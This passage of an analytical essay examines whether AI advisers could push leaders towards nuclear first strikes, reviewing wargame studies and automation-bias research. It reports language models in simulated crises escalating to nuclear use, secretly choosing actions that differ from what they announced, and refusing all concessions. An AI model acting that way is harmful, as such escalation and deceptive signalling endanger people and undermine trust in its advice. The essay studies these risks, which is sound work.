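Taken literally, this rejects claim A. The three leaders gave no date for the dialogue and announced no arms control talks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals and nobody would have to comply with it. Xi called for mechanisms to manage crises, according to City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration*. Bessent mentioned a "very robust discussion" about containing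 the growth of nuclear weapons.

Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed in 1985 that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought," but both countries went on deploying accurate new missiles. The five oldest nuclear powers repeated the statement in January 2022, seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine and began making nuclear threats. The statement is still useful because a leader who has made it in public would find it harder to argue for a war of choice.

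It offers less protection against a war that starts from fear, because a president convinced that missiles are coming may fire first even if she expects nobody to win.

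## Would AI advisers push leaders towards striking first?

A president who believes that missiles are coming will usually believe it because of a report. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could help write such reports, and they could make a first strike look better or worse than it is. Norland's decision depends on q, the chance that Westmark will attack, and s, how much Norland would lose by striking first. An adviser that overestimates q or underestimates s makes war more likely.

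Even modest overconfidence in an AI adviser can greatly lower the threshold for striking. In the earlier case, Norland loses 2 if its strike succeeds and 100 if it fails, as much as if Norland were struck. If the adviser gives the plan a 95 per cent chance of working, Norland should strike when q, the chance of a Westmark attack, is above about 7 per cent. But if only 80 per cent of the plans the adviser rates this highly would really work, the correct threshold is about 22 per cent. A president who put q at 15 per cent would start a war because of the adviser's mistake.

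### Payne's simulated crises

Kenneth Payne, who argued in 2018 that AI should favour attackers, has since studied how language models behave when they play national leaders. For *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models led two invented nuclear powers, one with 1,944 warheads and the other with 347 warheads but a much larger army.

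On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The list of 30 actions ran from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and other cities. Both sides moved at the same time. Whichever chose the more aggressive action gained territory, and a lead of five points won the game outright. To simulate accidents, Payne gave the game a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing a nuclear threat or attack with an action one to three steps higher on the list, and the opponent couldn't tell that this was an accident.

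In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side reached or passed the level Payne calls tactical nuclear use. That figure may slightly overstate the share of games with a nuclear attack, because two of the higher steps on his scale are threats against cities. The table gives the results for each model. Its figures for wins exclude games that models played against themselves.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
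|---|---|---|---|
| Games reaching limited nuclear use or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Games reaching a nuclear threat against cities or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Games reaching an all-out nuclear attack | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

Models launched an all-out attack three times, but only Gemini chose one deliberately. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a final warning or a campaign of smaller nuclear strikes, and the accident rule turned it into an attack on cities. (Payne's footnotes sometimes describe these as GPT-5.2's own choices.)

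The models gave reasons familiar from the Cold War. Claude often wrote that backing down would invite challenges elsewhere. Gemini described its reputation for unpredictability as a tool. GPT-5.2 mostly held back when it had no deadline, and lost. Close to defeat on the last turn of one game, it wrote that using nuclear weapons was extremely dangerous but that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat". It then ordered a limited nuclear strike and won. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when losing badly.

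### A limited strike is not a disarming one

None of this shows that the models favoured a disarming first strike, because Payne's list of options didn't include one. A model could attack a military target, a base in the enemy's homeland or several targets at once, but it couldn't order an attack on all of the enemy's nuclear forces. The most extreme option was an attack on cities, which would leave the enemy able to retaliate with its missiles.

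The rules also made disarming the enemy practically impossible. If both sides chose the most extreme action, each would lose about 18 per cent of its nuclear strength that turn, before an adjustment for the balance of forces. A limited nuclear strike in these games was therefore a way to frighten the opponent or gain ground, but opponents de-escalated after only about a quarter of nuclear threats and attacks.

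One of Payne's seven scenarios did deal with preemption. He told both models that the enemy might launch within hours and that "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate." The instructions stated this, which is claim A, as fact. Gemini acted on it within four turns, writing that the "window for preemptive action is closing". Because Gemini was given claim A and did not work it out for itself, the episode provides little evidence about whether AI analysis would lead a government to that claim. It does suggest that a government that already believed claim A, and wrote it into its adviser's instructions, could easily get the belief back as advice.

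In the same scenario, Claude pulled its forces back. It wrote that its intelligence had significant gaps and that acting on an error could cause the nuclear war it wanted to prevent. It later escalated and won.

### How the scoring rewards escalation

Payne's rules gave territory to the more aggressive side, so a model that always held back would tend to lose. An attack on cities could also end the game at once if it took the attacker's lead to five points. The victim then had no further turn to retaliate, and the attacker won without losing a city. The outcome counted as mutual destruction only if both sides ordered all-out attacks on the same turn. Real leaders have to consider what happens after a strike, which these rules often left out.

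Payne's partial answer is that he gave the models the same instructions and they behaved very differently, so the instructions can't explain everything. When GPT-5.2 played itself, neither side did more than hint at nuclear weapons in 40 turns. This is good evidence that the models differ, but much weaker evidence about how often any of them would recommend nuclear weapons in a crisis with realistic consequences. Payne says that 21 games are too few for firm statistics.

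The deadlines were also artificially rigid. GPT-5.2 escalated when it was told that the game would end on a certain turn and the loser would be unable to recover, whereas a president can often ask for another day. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) says that leaders in a crisis sometimes need to slow things down to let tempers cool. The deadlines in Payne's games prevented that. An officer with a warning of incoming missiles may not be able to slow things down either, so GPT-5.2's escalation is more worrying for launch on warning than for a slow dispute over a strait.

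### What changed between 2024 and 2026

An earlier experiment had more countries and a wider choice of peaceful actions. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) simulated eight countries for 14 days, with the same model controlling all eight in each simulation. The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama-2-Chat and a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. Each country could choose from 27 actions, including trade agreements, cyberattacks and, if it had the weapons, nuclear strikes. Some simulations began with an invasion or a cyberattack, and others began peacefully.

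All five models escalated to some degree, often suddenly, and most did so even when the simulation began peacefully. They tended to build up their forces in response to one another but rarely used nuclear weapons. Some of the models' explanations also worried Rivera and colleagues, because they relied on deterrence and on the advantages of striking first.

A third experiment makes it hard to believe that newer models are more willing to use nuclear weapons, even though these two could suggest it. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight recent models to recommend what a country should do in 76 nuclear crises. The models had five choices: no escalation, a conventional threat, a conventional attack, a nuclear threat or a nuclear attack. Every model recommended a nuclear attack in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers. Nuclear threats were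 much more common, at 8 to 22 per cent.

GPT-5.2 took part in both of the 2026 experiments. It reached nuclear use in all of Payne's games with a deadline but hardly ever recommended it in Jensen and colleagues' experiment. The model was the same, so most of the difference must come from the tests. Part of it comes from the number of choices in each game. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, so the two players made about 31 choices per game. If each choice carried an independent 2 per cent chance of a nuclear attack, 47 per cent of such games would include at least one. The scoring and the deadlines probably account for much of the rest.

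Small changes in wording also affect some models. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was an option, DeepSeek's rate of nuclear threats and attacks rose by 8.3 percentage points and GPT-5.2's by 4.2. Several other models hardly changed. The country being advised made a bigger difference. Averaged across the models, the rate was 31 per cent for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in doctrine, and Jensen and colleagues don't call it bias.

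None of the three experiments had a model judge whether a disarming strike would work, given a list of the enemy's forces and the quality of the intelligence about them. This weakens all three as evidence about the hypothesis, because a president considering such a strike would depend on that advice.

### Are people any more careful?

Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues compared the models with human players. Payne describes an experiment that did, in which Max Lamparth, Jacquelyn Schneider and others gave national security experts and language models a crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive. But the game had no nuclear options, so it can't show which group would be quicker to use nuclear weapons.

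Human players aren't always cautious. In Schneider's war games, some of the groups that could attack an opponent's nuclear command system launched a nuclear attack. Those games had different rules from Payne's, so their results can't be compared directly with his.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) distinguishes chatbots that advise people from systems that propose plans and agents that act on their own. The models in Payne's and Rivera's studies played the leader and acted on their own, but a president who reads a model's report can ignore it, ask for another or telephone her rival. Rivera and colleagues warn that this protection could weaken if busy officials came to follow the advice with little thought, because the model would then in effect be making the decision.

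Relying too much on a machine in this way is called automation bias. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested for it in 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 young members of the public from nine countries. Each person had a few seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from either an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer.

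The cadets were harder to mislead than the public. Kahn and colleagues estimated that when the AI's advice was wrong and people could check it against the picture, a cadet had about an 8 per cent chance of switching to the wrong answer, compared with 18 per cent for a member of the public. Cadets paid little attention to whether the adviser was a machine, but they were nearly twice as likely to change their answer if they read that the adviser had been extensively tested.

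Both groups also rejected a good deal of correct advice. Kahn and colleagues mention a real example from 1988, when the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. By their account, the ship's computer had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew overruled it.

The experiment is encouraging about training, but its conditions were very different from those of a nuclear crisis. The cadets could check the advice against a picture, whereas a president couldn't check a map of Westmark's submarines by looking at the sea. The cadets' sensible habit of trusting well-tested systems would also be hard to apply, because nobody can test a complete disarming strike in advance. The public took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets, so greater familiarity with AI may explain part of the gap between the two groups.

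### Overconfidence, distrust and calibration

Horowitz, a co-author of that experiment, thinks trust in a new technology often passes through three stages. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* he calls the first the automation bias period, when people think the technology works better than it does. The second, after some disappointments, is a trust gap, when the technology has improved but people don't believe it. The third is calibration, when people have enough experience that their expectations match its real performance.

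The first stage is the most dangerous for this argument. A government might believe that AI has found all of its rival's missiles when it has found only most of them, and take risks in a crisis that it would otherwise avoid. The trust gap creates a different danger. Suppose Norland's radar falsely shows an attack and a good AI system correctly identifies the fault. Officers who distrust the system may ignore it and advise the president to launch.

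Horowitz calls the model notional and accepts that a serious accident could make people distrustful again. He also reports that in his earlier work with Lauren Kahn, people who knew only a little about AI tended to trust it too much. This is worrying because a president is more likely to resemble those people than the specialists who built the system.

Another problem with applying the model to a first strike is that people become calibrated by comparing predictions with results. Norland can do this for software that tracks Westmark's trucks, but not for software that predicts the result of a disarming strike. Its officers might reach the third stage with the tracking software and then wrongly extend their justified confidence in it to the strike software.

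Horowitz also argues that states confident of their ability to retaliate will take fewer risks with AI in their nuclear forces. They have less to gain from automating warnings or launch procedures, and just as much to lose from an accident. He suggests this may explain why American officials seem unenthusiastic about putting AI into core nuclear tasks while Russia has shown interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons. North Korea and Pakistan might be even more tempted. He says future evidence will have to settle the question, and the present evidence is thin.

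If he is right, the states most afraid of a disarming strike would be the most likely to automate their response to it. Norland's confidence would not remove that danger. It could keep AI out of its own launch procedures and still use AI to hunt for Westmark's submarines, which might lead Westmark to hand more of its early warning to software that wasn't ready.

### Could better analysis discourage a strike?

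A good AI adviser could also make a first strike harder to justify. Military staffs have an interest in presenting their plans as workable, and a president may have only an hour to find the weak points. An AI system could list the plan's assumptions, identify which would ruin it if wrong, and report a range of results instead of one reassuring average. It might also find a single hidden flaw that could leave half the targets intact.

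Horowitz argues that software that recognised an attack sooner would give leaders more time to think, which should reduce the pressure to fire first. An honest analysis would also show leaders how much could go wrong in a strike on mobile launchers.

But a model can describe a risk without recommending caution. In one of Payne's games, Claude wrote that it might be giving too little weight to the dangers of escalation, and on the same turn it threatened to destroy the enemy's cities. In two others, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2 had often failed to carry out its threats and predicted that it would hold back again. Both times, GPT-5.2 then launched an all-out nuclear attack. Across the tournament, between 6 and 11 per cent of each model's predictions were at least 200 points too low on a scale that went up to 1,000.

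Governments could also choose the advice they want. If Norland's generals dislike a cautious report, they can reword the question, give the model a more alarming summary of the intelligence, or use a different model. Officials have always been able to look for advisers who agree with them, but software makes this quicker and makes the final report look more objective than it is. A simple protection would be to put the same question to several models many times, in different wordings, and show the president how much the answers varied.

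An AI adviser might give different advice each time it is asked the same question, and a president who saw only one answer would have no way of knowing this. Jensen and colleagues put every question to each model five times, with the choices in random order. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the questions about escalation. For 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or attack at least once and something non-nuclear at least once.

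### The same adviser on both sides

If Norland and Westmark used similar models, trained on much the same books and articles, they might receive similar advice. That could help to keep the peace if both models explained why a disarming strike would probably fail. But if both exaggerated its chances of success, they could give each government the same case for claim A, and each government might take the other's agreement as confirmation.

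The experiments offer a little evidence against the idea that similar models will get along. In each of Rivera's simulations, one model ran every country, and the countries still built up their forces against each other. In Payne's games between identical models, two copies of Claude were making nuclear moves by the fourth turn, and one had won by the seventh. Two copies of Gemini began making nuclear moves on the first turn, and their game ended on the ninth. Two copies of GPT-5.2 held back for all 40 turns. But Payne ran only one such game per model, each with a different kind of crisis.

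Two rival governments using identical models may still get different advice. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five when asked about a certain crisis. If each government asks once, there is a 4 per cent chance that both receive that recommendation and a 32 per cent chance that only one does. The governments would also give their models different instructions and secret intelligence, which would make the answers differ more.

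Different models could misread each other. In Payne's games, Claude kept going further than it had announced. GPT-5.2 concluded that Claude was bad at judging its own behaviour, but Claude's explanations suggest that it was doing this on purpose. Nationality is a poor guide to which models would clash. In tests by Jensen and colleagues, the Chinese models GLM and DeepSeek recommended nuclear threats most often, but ERNIE, also Chinese, had the lowest rate of nuclear recommendations.

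How AI advisers would affect two human governments is conjecture, because in these experiments the models either played the leaders or answered questions with nobody acting on the advice. Westmark might obtain a copy of Norland's model and use it to predict what advice Norland's president was getting. If the copy recommended a first strike in 5 runs out of 100, Westmark might raise its estimate of the danger, even if Norland's president never saw such a recommendation or would have rejected it. If Norland knew that Westmark was running these tests, it would have to wonder how Westmark had reacted to the results.
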